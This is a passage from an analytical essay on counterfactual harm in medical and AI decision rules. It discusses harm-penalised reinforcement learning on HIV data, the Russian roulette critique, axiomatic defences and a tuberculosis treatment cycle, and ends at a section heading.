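Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values for ρ. If outcomes are normal, values from −1 to 1 cover every possible level of expected harm, because expected harm is highest when outcomes are paired in opposite rank order (ρ = −1) and lowest when they are paired in the same order (ρ = 1). But this range doesn't cover every possible harm rate. In the example, no value of ρ gives a harm rate above 0.43, while we calculate that other ways of pairing the same two distributions give rates up to about 0.87. In those pairings, most patients lose a little and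 a few gain a great deal.

### Two guarantees and their limits

Li, Wu and Shi prove that the learned policy comes close to the best possible penalised return. They bound the shortfall with three terms, which come from errors in the estimated harm rates, errors in fitting the action values, and the arbitrary starting guess. The second term shrinks with more data, and the third with each round of Q-iteration. All three grow as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

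A second theorem bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best penalised policy. The bound is tighter when few states have two actions of nearly equal value. It doesn't cap the harm itself, because with a small β the best penalised policy may harm many patients, and the learned policy will do about as much harm.

The theorems also require accurate harm rates. If the true correlation in the example were 0 and the designer assumed 0.9, the estimated harm rate would converge to 0.23 instead of 0.41, however many patients the records covered. The theorems would then apply only to the designer's mistaken definition of harm.

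A designer who wants to cap harm can still use the method, because for any β, the best penalised policy has the highest return among all policies that do no more harm than it does. To meet a particular cap, the designer has to try different values of β and see how much harm results.

### Simulations without individual differences

Li, Wu and Shi tested the method on two simulated populations of 1,000 patients over 20 steps, and repeated each test 100 times. A single number X describes a patient's state, and the agent chooses between the default action, a = 0, and an alternative, a = 1. In the simpler simulation, the outcome is

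Y = 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.6aX + noise

The table compares agents that have different harm penalties to an agent that ignores harm, a policy that chooses at random, and the policy that generated the data.

| Policy | Discounted reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| β = 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 |
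| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random | 1.548 | 0.134 |
| Source of the data | 1.249 | 0.133 |

By these figures, the smallest penalty cuts harm by 44% and reward by only 2%. Above β = 0.5, harm stops falling but reward keeps dropping, and at β = 0.7 the agent gets less reward than one that chooses at random. The paper's main comparison gives β as 0.5, but its numbers match those for β = 0.1. In the second simulation, which uses curved relationships, β = 0.6 cuts harm by 30% and reward by 1%, while β = 0.9 cuts harm by 64% and reward by 11%.

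The simulations are an easy test, because they set ρ to 1 and use the same noise for both actions. The alternative then has the same effect on everyone in a given state, so it harms either all of them or none. An agent could identify the harmful states from average outcomes alone. The four patients in the opening example are a harder case, because they are in the same state but respond differently to surgery.

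The harm figures are also hard to interpret. In the simpler simulation, the alternative harms a patient only if X is positive, so a policy that used it only when X was negative would do no harm. Yet the reported harm never falls below 0.043, probably because the printed formula for average harm includes every patient whom the alternative would harm, even those who get the default. If so, an agent can lower the figure only by moving patients into states with a lower X.

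### The HIV results

The method's main application uses records of 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV over 60 months. Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022), in *The Health Gym*, generated the records with a neural network trained on EuResist, a large database of HIV treatment, so that researchers could work with realistic data without risking patients' privacy.

The monthly outcome is a score from Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection*. It depends on the viral load V (the amount of virus in the blood), the count T of CD4 immune cells, and the number M of mutations that make the virus resistant to drugs:

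- if the virus is detectable: −0.7 log V + 0.6 log T − 0.2M
- if it is undetectable: 5 + 0.6 log T − 0.2M

The synthetic records don't include mutations, so a score based on them has to omit the last term. Most monthly values also don't come from a new test. Kuo, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enriching Data Science and Health Care Education* that doctors typically measure viral load several times in the first year and then annually.

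Li, Wu and Shi sort the base drug combinations into two groups and the options for an additional drug into two more, which gives the agent four actions, one of which is the default. If their numbering follows the order of Kuo and colleagues' list of drugs, the default includes either nevirapine or efavirenz as the additional drug. Fewer than 10% of the synthetic records include either one, so this default would be neither usual care nor the absence of treatment.

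The agent that ignores harm has an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. Choosing at random gives 3.360 and 0.339, and past treatment gives 3.345 and 0.383. The table shows the results for the harm-averse agent.

| | Outcome, β = 3 | Harm rate, β = 3 | Outcome, β = 5 | Harm rate, β = 5 | Outcome, β = 7 | Harm rate, β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 5.112 | 0.081 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
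| ρ = 0.5 | 5.317 | 0.126 | 5.085 | 0.109 | 4.901 | 0.065 |
| ρ = 1 | 5.701 | 0.130 | 5.246 | 0.113 | 5.066 | 0.077 |

The harm-averse agent's harm rate is 51% to 76% lower than that of the agent that ignores harm, and its average outcome is 6% to 19% lower. These results change little with ρ. However, the harm rates of the three comparison policies are identical to three decimals at every ρ, which is inconsistent with the formula. In a state where both actions have the same standard deviation, a harm rate of 0.268 at ρ = 0 would fall to 0.19 at ρ = 0.5 and to zero at ρ = 1. Li, Wu and Shi probably calculated the comparison policies' harm only once, in which case the comparison is fair for at most one of the three correlations.

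The formula also assumes that outcomes are normally distributed, but the HIV score jumps by more than 5 points when the virus becomes undetectable. The scores therefore form two clusters, which a normal distribution fits poorly.

To estimate how a new policy would perform, Li, Wu and Shi use the months in which patients received the treatment the policy would choose, and give more weight to rarer treatments. Because the weights reflect only the current month's treatment, the estimates apply to patients in the condition their past treatment left them in, which may differ from their condition under the new policy.

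The HIV results show that the penalty changes the agent's choices in the intended direction, but they are weak evidence about which drugs harm patients. Kuo and colleagues trained one agent on the real HIV records and another on the synthetic ones. The agent trained on synthetic data chose one drug combination 24% of the time, while the other agent never chose it. They add that the records may lack important information, such as whether patients took their drugs, yet the harm calculation assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

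### Harm judged one month at a time

Each month, the agent compares its action with the default action in the patient's current state, rather than comparing the patient's whole course of treatment with the course they would have had under the default. This matters because, as Parbhoo and colleagues warn, a drug that works now can lead to resistant virus that is hard to control later.

Suppose the default drug gives every patient a score of 5 in each of two months, or 10 in total. A new drug gives every patient 6 in the first month. In the second month, half of the patients who took it have resistant virus and score 1 on either drug, while the other half score 10 on either drug. Their totals are 7 and 16, which average 11.5, so the agent prescribes the new drug.

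The harm rate is zero in both months because the new drug does better than the default in the first month and equally well in the second, so no value of β would change the agent's choice. Yet half the patients end up 3 points worse off than if they had taken the default drug throughout. An agent that applied the same penalty to the two-month total would refuse the new drug if β were above 3.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A drug that causes side effects in the first month and a large improvement in the second has a high harm rate at first, even if every patient who takes it is better off overall.

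Li, Wu and Shi also allow the default action to vary with the patient's state, so that it can follow an existing treatment policy. The agent still starts each comparison from the state that its own earlier choices produced, so it doesn't compare whole courses of treatment. Comparing whole courses would require further assumptions about how each patient's illness would have developed under the other policy. Judging harm step by step avoids those assumptions and lets the agent use standard learning methods.

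### Prediction sets for human experts

A designer can sometimes assume that an action never harms people in certain situations, instead of choosing a correlation. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) do this in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* for software that helps experts make classifications, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a skin condition. The software narrows the possible answers to a short list, called a prediction set, and the expert must choose from it. This can raise average accuracy, but it harms someone if the expert would have been right alone and is wrong with the list.

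They assume that an expert who finds the right answer on a longer list would also find it on any shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, a form of monotonicity, the software can do harm only by leaving out the right answer. The harm rate is then the share of cases in which the expert would be right without the software and the list omits the right answer. A designer can calculate this from experts' unaided answers before anyone uses the software.

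The designer can also use those answers to cap the harm rate. The method counts one extra harmful case as a safety margin. With 100 sample cases and a cap of 5%, for instance, it allows at most 4 harmful ones, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%. The cap then holds on average for new cases of the same kind.

As with ρ, no experiment can confirm the assumption. Straitouri and colleagues therefore offer a weaker assumption that experiments can check: experts are at least as accurate on average with a shorter list, provided it contains the right answer. Their experiment with 2,751 people supported this, except when the task was very easy.

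The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm rate. Suppose experts working alone are right in 77% of cases, and the list omits the right answer in 5% of cases, including 3% in which the expert would have been right alone. The harm rate is then at least 3%. The upper limit adds the 21% of cases in which the expert is wrong alone and the list contains the right answer, because the list might cause up to that many new mistakes while correcting the old ones. This makes the upper limit 24%. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the two limits was often large in their data too.

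Under the stronger assumption, they tested the software on noisy photographs that people had to sort into 16 categories. Every version that removed any options did some harm. On the hardest photographs, the versions with the highest average accuracy exceeded a 1% cap on harm. On easier ones, raising accuracy hardly conflicted with limiting harm.

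## Two games of Russian roulette

The HIV agent needed an assumed correlation because nobody knows how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related. In Russian roulette, the outcomes seem clearly independent, since one spin of a cylinder has no effect on another. But Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) show in *Russian roulette* that, under this assumption, penalizing counterfactual harm leads to a choice that hardly anyone would make.

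A player has to fire a gun, by default one with six chambers and one bullet. The player may switch to a gun with seven chambers and one bullet, which cuts the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the switch lowers both the shortfall probability and the downside variance by 1/42. It raises CVaR over the worst 20% of cases from 0.17 to 0.29 and leaves CVaR over the worst 10% at 0. An agent that maximises expected utility minus a penalty based on any of these measures makes the switch.

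A harm-averse agent also considers how each player would have fared with the other gun. If the spins are independent, the players fall into four groups:

- 30/42 survive with either gun
- 6/42 survive only with the seven-chamber gun, so the switch saves them
- 5/42 survive only with the six-chamber gun, so the switch kills them
- 1/42 die with either gun

Gelman and Mikhaeil award half a point for each life the switch saves and deduct one point for each death it causes. The switch scores 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the agent keeps the six-chamber gun. The harm-penalised utility with λ = 1 leads to the same choice, and we calculate that the agent refuses the switch for any λ above 0.2. If 4,200 people played and refused the switch, 100 more would die on average than if they had all switched.

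### How the verdict depends on the coupling

The switch lowers the death rate by 1/42, so if it kills a share q of players, it must save a share q + 1/42. Its score is then

0.5(q + 1/42) − q = 1/84 − q/2

By the bounds for binary outcomes, the death rates allow any q from 0 to 1/7. The score is positive only if q is below 1/42.

To see how little q can matter to a player, suppose a computer replaces both cylinders and draws a number from 1 to 42. Seven of the numbers are fatal with the first gun and six with the second. The programmer decides how many numbers are fatal with both.

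| Numbers fatal with both guns | Saved by the switch | Killed by the switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/42 | 0 | +1/84 |
| 5 | 2/42 | 1/42 | 0 |
| 1 | 6/42 | 5/42 | −1/21 |
| 0 | 7/42 | 6/42 | −5/84 |

The third row has the same figures as two independent spins. In every row the player faces a risk of 1/6 with one gun and 1/7 with the other, and has no reason to care which numbers the programmer picked. The harm-averse agent switches guns in the first row and refuses to switch in the last two.

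Gelman's blog post *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021) gives an older example from a correspondent named Vickers, in which everyone throws two coins and dies if either lands heads. Taking away one coin cuts the risk of death from 75% to 50%, but Vickers denies that there are hidden types of people who respond to the removal. By our calculation, a harm penalty would make the choice depend on whether the remaining coin falls the same way it would have with two coins. If it does, taking away the other coin harms nobody. If each person makes a fresh throw, the removal saves 37.5% of people and kills 12.5%, and an agent with a harm penalty λ above 2 would keep both coins.

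*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) argues that independence is the right assumption when a model already includes every cause of the outcome and only chance remains. This answers the possible objection that independence is a bad guess at the coupling, because any other coupling would link the two outcomes through something that doesn't exist. In the computer version, the shared number is a real link, so the model would have to include it. The statistician Philip Dawid, who otherwise opposes the use of counterfactuals, suggested the same assumption in 2000.

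Beckers concedes that listing every cause can be very hard in practice, except mainly for computer programs and other systems that people have built. But independence is a very safe assumption for two spinning cylinders, so the harm-averse agent makes a bad choice even when it knows the coupling. This problem differs from the one in the earlier cases.

### Chance and genes

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the error to the idea that a player's fate with each gun is a fixed trait of that player, when in fact the spin decides it. Their remedy is to use stochastic potential outcomes, which give each person a probability of survival under each action instead of a fixed result. The agent compares the two probabilities for each person and only then gives extra weight to losses. Every player's chance of survival rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so the switch scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and the agent makes it.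 (The paper misprints the 5/6 as 1/6 at one point, but the result is right.)

The score matches the first row of the table, in which the switch kills nobody. Under the remedy, an action harms a person only if it raises that person's own risk of a bad outcome. The remedy therefore penalizes any increase in shortfall probability for each person separately and gives no credit for decreases.

The order of the steps matters more than how the game is described. Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe the game by whether there is a bullet in the firing chamber, which determines whether the player dies. If the agent still evaluates each pair of spins before averaging, the score is again −1/21. In *Stochastic potential outcomes*, an exchange on Gelman's blog, Ang Yu proposes calling the gun the intervention and the bullet the treatment, so chance determines who gets a bullet. Yu regards this as the same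 solution under different names.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast roulette with a medical case that has the same numbers. An antidote for an otherwise fatal snakebite works for everyone except people with a certain genetic condition, which 1/6 of people have. A new antidote fails only in people with a different, independent condition, which 1/7 of people have. Doctors can't tell who has which condition and must choose one antidote for everybody.

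Of 4,200 patients, 700 die with the old antidote and 600 with the new one. The new antidote saves 600 of those 700 but kills 500 people whom the old one would have cured. For each of those 500, the probability of survival drops from 1 to 0, so the remedy doesn't change the score of −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that the asymmetric utility gives a different recommendation here. They suggest that one possible reason for keeping the old antidote is that this kind of social engineering would reduce people's control over their own lives. They don't think this reason applies to roulette, because switching to the safer gun harms no identifiable person.

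A trial comparing the two guns would find the same death rates as a trial comparing the two antidotes, so death rates can't show whether the remedy should change the verdict. Repeating a treatment on the same people could help distinguish the two cases, because a patient whom the new antidote cures once would be cured every time, while a player who survives one spin may die on the next. Repetition is more practical for headaches, which recur and are rarely fatal, than for snakebites that could kill the patient.

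Another of their examples makes the line between chance and fixed traits less clear. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The numbers determine in advance which customers leave, just as genes determine how the snakebite patients respond to the antidotes. But the groups don't differ in any way that matters, so Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat the losses as random. The same could be true of the snakebite patients, if the two genetic conditions affect only how people respond to the antidotes.

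Many treatments involve both chance and lasting differences between people. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a headache drug that never helps people with migraine but helps other patients with some probability. A new drug helps some of the migraine patients and works less well for the rest. Suppose the two groups are the same size and have these success rates:

| | Migraine | Other headaches | Average |
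|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| New drug | 30% | 50% | 40% |

With the remedy, the new drug has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent accepts it if λ is below 2. If we instead give each patient two fixed outcomes, independent within each group, the expected benefit is 0.25 and the expected harm is 0.15. The agent then refuses the new drug if λ is above about 0.67.

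The harm of 0.05 is also the minimum that Kallus's method would give from the group averages, and dividing the patients into finer groups could raise that minimum. Anyone who uses the remedy must therefore decide which differences between patients are lasting traits and which are due to chance.

### The axiomatic defence

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that the asymmetric utility violates the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These are four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

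- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries
- transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers
- continuity: a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't reverse a preference

An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that violates them may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

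Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that whether a harm-averse agent violates the axioms depends on how the prizes are defined. The agent violates them if the only prizes are survival and death. But a prize could also specify which gun the player fired and what would have happened with each gun. This gives eight possible prizes, and "survived, but would have died with the other gun" is a different prize from "survived, and would have survived anyway". A counterfactual utility gives each prize a number, and the agent satisfies all four axioms because it maximises the average of these numbers.

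They also identify the axiom that separates the two sides. It requires the agent to be indifferent to what would have happened otherwise, as long as the action and the distribution of its actual outcomes stay the same. An agent that also accepts this axiom has an ordinary utility function.

The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but consistency is a weak requirement that even very odd preferences can meet. A player who refuses the safer gun because seven is an unlucky number is also consistent, as long as each prize is defined to include which gun the player fired. The axioms don't imply that either refusal is wise. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki don't claim that they do, and hold that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers which utility to adopt.

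They add that counterfactual utilities can explain how people actually choose. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four, so no utility that depends only on the money received fits both preferences. A utility that includes regret over the option not taken can. Gelman wrote on the same blog that such utilities can make sense psychologically, but not as a standard for how institutions should decide.

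### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also argue that the verdict on the guns seems absurd only because of the setting. In their alternative example, a judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may mean jail until trial. Five sixths of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and six sevenths under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. They argue that a judge may reasonably choose release, because avoiding the harms of state coercion can matter more than preventing some crimes.

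Release does seem defensible here, but perhaps because of the burden of bail rather than counterfactual harm. Cash bail also burdens the 71% of defendants who would avoid rearrest either way, and the asymmetric utility gives their burden no weight. A judge could instead subtract a fixed amount of utility for imposing bail. We calculate that this judge would choose release whenever that amount was more than 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest, without considering any counterfactuals. The safer gun imposes no comparable burden on the player, which may be why the same numbers seem absurd in roulette and reasonable for bail.

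### Objections to the remedy

According to Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, the remedy is ambiguous. When every outcome is 0 or 1, several formulas express the same asymmetric utility. One awards half a point if the new outcome is better and deducts a point if it is worse. Another, with y₀ for the outcome under the default and y₁ for the outcome under the switch, is

0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁)

When we put in survival probabilities, the first formula gives the safer gun a score of +0.5 and the second gives it −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula, which multiplies by the size of the difference, gives it +1/84. So a designer who applies the remedy must also choose a formula.

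They also object that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to keep. Given the two guns, the agent chooses the one with the higher probability of survival, as it would with no aversion to harm. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such rule for choosing between two actions gives the same recommendations as a rule that scores each action only by its own average outcome.

The objection holds for roulette and for any group whose members all have the same probabilities. But the asymmetry can remain when groups have different probabilities and everyone must have the same treatment. In the headache example, an agent that uses the remedy with λ = 3 refuses the new drug, even though the drug's average success rate is 10 points higher. The remedy keeps the agent from imposing worse odds on some patients to benefit others, which is closer to the original purpose than refusing better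 odds for everyone.

Their remaining objection is that the remedy violates the independence axiom, but their example relies on the formula that leaves out the size of the difference. It compares a switch that always kills with one that saves 40% of people and kills the other 60%. The second is clearly better, yet that formula scores both −1. Gelman and Mikhaeil's formula scores them −1 and −0.2, so the violation disappears in this example.

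### What "first, do no harm" asks of a doctor

An earlier version of the axiomatic paper defended the verdict using the example of a physician instead of a judge. It suggested that, in keeping with the principle of "do no harm", a physician might reasonably prefer standard care to a treatment with better average results. In a May blog post, *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil (2026) questions whether the principle means this.

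The phrase "first, do no harm" isn't in the Hippocratic Oath. Mikhaeil cites research by Cedric Smith that traces it to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. The American physician Louis Lasagna objected that following it literally would deny everyone important treatment, since only inert remedies are sure to do no harm. He wanted doctors to balance possible gains against possible harm. The Hippocratic writings do contain a fuller instruction, "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads it as a commitment to respect each patient and stay within the rules of the profession, not as a formula for weighing deaths caused against lives saved. On this view, statisticians should estimate the risks and benefits, and patients should weigh them with their doctors according to their own values.

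This weakens the appeal to medical tradition, but a defender of harm aversion can appeal instead to the view, held by many people, that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. A reader commenting on the post attributes this view to omission bias, the tendency to give less weight to harm from inaction than to harm from action. The reader imagines people who don't know whether they will be among the few whom a vaccine kills or the many whom the disease would kill without it. None of them would want a rule that blocked the vaccine.

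The snakebite patients are in that position, because none of them knows which genetic condition they have. Each would cut their own risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7 by taking the new antidote, just as the roulette player does by switching guns. The distinction between chance and genes explains why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't justify refusing the new antidote on the patients' behalf. Justifying that refusal would require a further claim, such as that doctors must not expose people to a new danger without their consent, and that claim wouldn't apply if the patients consented.

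### Finding out whom a treatment would harm

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that treating potential outcomes as real makes sense only if the present state of the universe fully determines its future. Their simplest objection, which Sarvet and Stensrud share, is that fewer patients recover whenever a harm penalty changes the decision.

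In one of their examples, 49% of men recover if treated and 21% recover if not. In records of men who chose for themselves, 49% chose treatment and recovered, 21% declined it and recovered, and 30% didn't recover. The men who chose treatment and recovered already account for the full 49% who would recover if every man were treated, so the men who would decline treatment must never recover when they get it. By the same reasoning, the men who would choose treatment never recover without it. Treatment therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%.

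A doctor who requires three units of benefit for each unit of harm (λ = 2) would treat none of the patients, and the recovery rate would be 21% instead of 49%. This is a far greater loss than in roulette, where refusing the safer gun leads to one extra death per 42 players.

But the example also gives doctors a reason to want to know the harm rate. If doctors asked each man what he wanted and followed his answer, 70% would recover. Dawid and Senn agree that a doctor who knows a man's preference should follow it, and the recovery rates within each group justify this without any penalty on harm. They doubt that real data would support such precise conclusions, because the men in the trial would have to resemble both the men in the records and the patient in front of the doctor.

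A genetic test would do the same for the snakebite patients. Doctors could give every patient an antidote that works, except those with both conditions, and deaths among 4,200 patients would fall from 600 to 100. When lasting traits determine whom a treatment kills, a high harm rate is a good reason to look for a test, but a much weaker reason to withhold the treatment that saves more lives. No test could help the roulette players, because nothing about them determines where the cylinder will stop.

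## Three tuberculosis treatments

Russian roulette offers a single choice between two guns. With three or more options, a doctor who compares them two at a time by counting the patients harmed may go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud show this with a hypothetical example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that can turn into active disease and kill. They score a patient's condition from 1 to 6:

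- 1: death within a year
- 2: extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists strong antibiotics
- 3: multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists weak antibiotics
- 4: latent tuberculosis, the condition in which every patient starts
- 5: cure with some side-effects
- 6: cure without side-effects

Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics prevent every death, but cause nausea and require a long course. Half the patients recover, while the other half take the drugs irregularly and develop extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics have no side-effects, but cure only one patient in six and leave the rest with multidrug-resistant disease.

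| | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 (probability 1/6) | 4 (probability 5/6) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (probability 1/2) | 5 (probability 1/2) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (probability 5/6) | 6 (probability 1/6) | 3.5 |

### Round in a circle

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics harm a patient only by lowering the patient's score from 4 to 2. Half of all patients score 2 on them, and those in this half who would otherwise have died make up at most 1/6 of all patients. The harm rate relative to no treatment is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2. Everyone else gains, so the doctor prescribes strong antibiotics.

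Weak antibiotics harm a patient relative to strong ones only if they turn a 5 into a 3. By the same reasoning, the harm rate is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the doctor switches to weak antibiotics. But relative to no treatment, weak antibiotics harm the patients who go from 4 to 3, who are between 2/3 and 5/6 of the total. The doctor now has a reason to stop treatment, and then to start again with strong antibiotics.

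Knowing the coupling wouldn't help. Sawant and Stensrud describe one in which healthier patients tend to do better whatever the doctor prescribes. It is the same-rank pairing used earlier to find the lowest expected harm. For every six patients, it gives these scores:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
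| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

(In the paper, the second row has a 6 instead of a 3 for weak antibiotics, which would contradict the trial results.) Four of the six patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, four do better on weak than on strong, and four do better on nothing than on weak.

A doctor who gives harm more weight might require w patients helped for every patient harmed before switching treatments. With this coupling, the circle persists for any w up to 2. Above 2, the doctor never switches, so patients stay on whichever treatment they started with.

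Sawant and Stensrud attribute the problem to how the harm rate counts benefits. It gives the same weight to strong antibiotics saving one patient in six from death as to weak antibiotics sparing one in six the side effects of a cure. The problem can't arise when the only outcomes are survival and death, because the share helped minus the share harmed is then the difference between two survival rates. Expected harm also avoids it, because expected benefit minus expected harm is always the difference between two averages.

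Weighting losses by their size also changes which antibiotic looks worse. We calculate an expected harm, relative to no treatment, of between 0.67 and 1 for strong antibiotics and between 0.67 and 0.83 for weak ones. Weak antibiotics harm more people, but each person harmed loses one point instead of two.

### Seven consistent rankings

A risk measure gives each treatment a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so its rankings can't form a cycle. But different measures, and different settings of one measure, give different rankings.

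| | No treatment | Strong | Weak | Safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR (worst 1/6) | 1 | 2 | 3 | weak, strong, none |
| CVaR (worst 5/6) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | none, strong, weak |
| Downside variance (target 3.5) | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.21 | weak, none, strong |
| Probability of less than 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | strong and weak tie, none |
| Probability of less than 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | weak, none, strong |
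| Probability of less than 4 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | none, strong, weak |
| Probability of less than 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | strong, weak, none |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 moves weak antibiotics from safest to least safe. A small change in the threshold led Alice's investment assistant to a reckless gamble, but here no option is reckless, and the threshold decides which outcomes count as bad. If only death counts, both antibiotics are perfectly safe, but if anything short of a cure counts, strong antibiotics are the safest choice.

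CVaR's ranking also reverses as the tail widens. Weak antibiotics rank first when the tail covers less than half of all cases, and giving no treatment ranks first when it covers more, until the tail includes everyone and all three options tie at 3.5.

Downside variance is steadier. Weak antibiotics have the lowest value for every target above 2 and below 6, because their usual score of 3 is never far below the target. But this measure depends on the distances between scores, and nothing about tuberculosis says that the step from death to resistant disease equals the step from a cure with side-effects to one without. Sawant and Stensrud offer two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order:

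| | Death | Extensively resistant | Multidrug-resistant | Latent | Cure, side-effects | Cure, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure scale | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Resistance scale | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

What we call the cure scale puts a wide gap between having tuberculosis and being free of it, while what we call the resistance scale treats latent infection as almost as good as a cure. We calculate that, with latent tuberculosis as the target, strong antibiotics have a lower downside variance than no treatment on the cure scale (2.0 against 4.2) but a higher one on the resistance scale (24.5 against 10.7). Shortfall probabilities are the same on both scales if the threshold marks the same condition. However, they rank the treatments differently at different thresholds, because no treatment first-order dominates the others.

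The choice of threshold also reflects a view of what harm is. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes the counterfactual account from two others. On a non-comparative account, people are harmed if they are badly off, which corresponds to a shortfall below whatever level counts as badly off. On a temporal account, they are harmed if they are worse off than before. Every patient in the example starts with latent tuberculosis, so the temporal measure of harm is the probability of scoring less than 4. It counts untreated patients who die as harmed, unlike the counterfactual account with no treatment as the default.

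At this threshold, added risk comes close to counterfactual harm. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics raise the probability of scoring less than 4 by 1/3, and weak antibiotics raise it by 2/3. These are the lowest possible harm rates, and they equal the true rates if the same-rank coupling holds. By contrast, a one-sided penalty on CVaR over the worst sixth is zero for both antibiotics. To track the harm rate, a designer could therefore choose the threshold at which the shortfall probability rises most.

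### Harm as a lower expected utility

Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend the interventionist definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than the default's. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* applies this definition to groups of patients who share measured characteristics, when the doctor knows whether the treatment raises or lowers average utility in each group. For instance, a treatment that is harmless on average can still be harmful for older patients if trials show that it makes them worse off.

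The argument for this definition comes from medical practice. Bioethicists judge a doctor who imposes a risk by a standard of due care. A new treatment can become part of standard care once trials show that it is no worse than the old one on average. Some patients may do worse on it than they would have on the old one, but a doctor who prescribes it has still met the standard. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that "harm" in "first, do no harm" can't simply mean counterfactual harm. That seems right about when to blame a doctor, but it doesn't show that the patients who did worse weren't harmed, since people can suffer harm that is nobody's fault.

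With the original scores, all three treatments average 3.5, so none is harmful relative to another. On the cure scale, the averages are 4.2 for no treatment, 6.0 for strong antibiotics and 5.0 for weak ones. On the resistance scale, they are 6.7, 5.0 and 5.8, which reverses the order. Each scale gives a consistent ranking, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable choice of scale can produce any order. The interventionist definition needs no coupling or threshold, but someone must still decide how much worse each outcome is than the next.

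Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that relying on trials alone wastes information about individuals, and that combining trials with records of patients' own choices improves decisions. In a later commentary they objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could do without counterfactuals. Their main evidence is the example of the men who choose their own treatment, which Dawid and Senn also discuss. The trial alone gives no sign that treatment kills anyone, but adding the records proves that it does.

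Sarvet and Stensrud reply that this comparison is uneven, because Mueller and Pearl use the records only in the counterfactual analysis. An interventionist can use them too, by including a man's preference among his characteristics. The interventionist then finds that treatment raises the death rate among men who would decline it, and so learns not to treat those men.

They then prove a general result for patients who either live or die. The data are enough to prove that a treatment does some counterfactual harm exactly when they are enough to prove that it raises the death rate, either overall or, if records are available, among those who would choose it or those who would decline it. Their claim that the two approaches agree in uncontroversial settings rests on this result, which also answers Mueller and Pearl's example.

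The agreement, however, is only about whether the data can prove that some harm occurs. It leaves open how much harm occurs and how much weight that harm deserves. A harm-averse agent and an interventionist still make different choices in Russian roulette.

The result also doesn't hold for graded outcomes. The tuberculosis trials prove that strong antibiotics leave at least a third of patients worse off than no treatment. But the average score is the same, so an interventionist who uses the original scores finds no harm. The two analyses would agree again if the interventionist checked the shortfall probability at every threshold instead of one average, because the data prove harm exactly when that probability rises at some threshold.

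### One default for all three treatments

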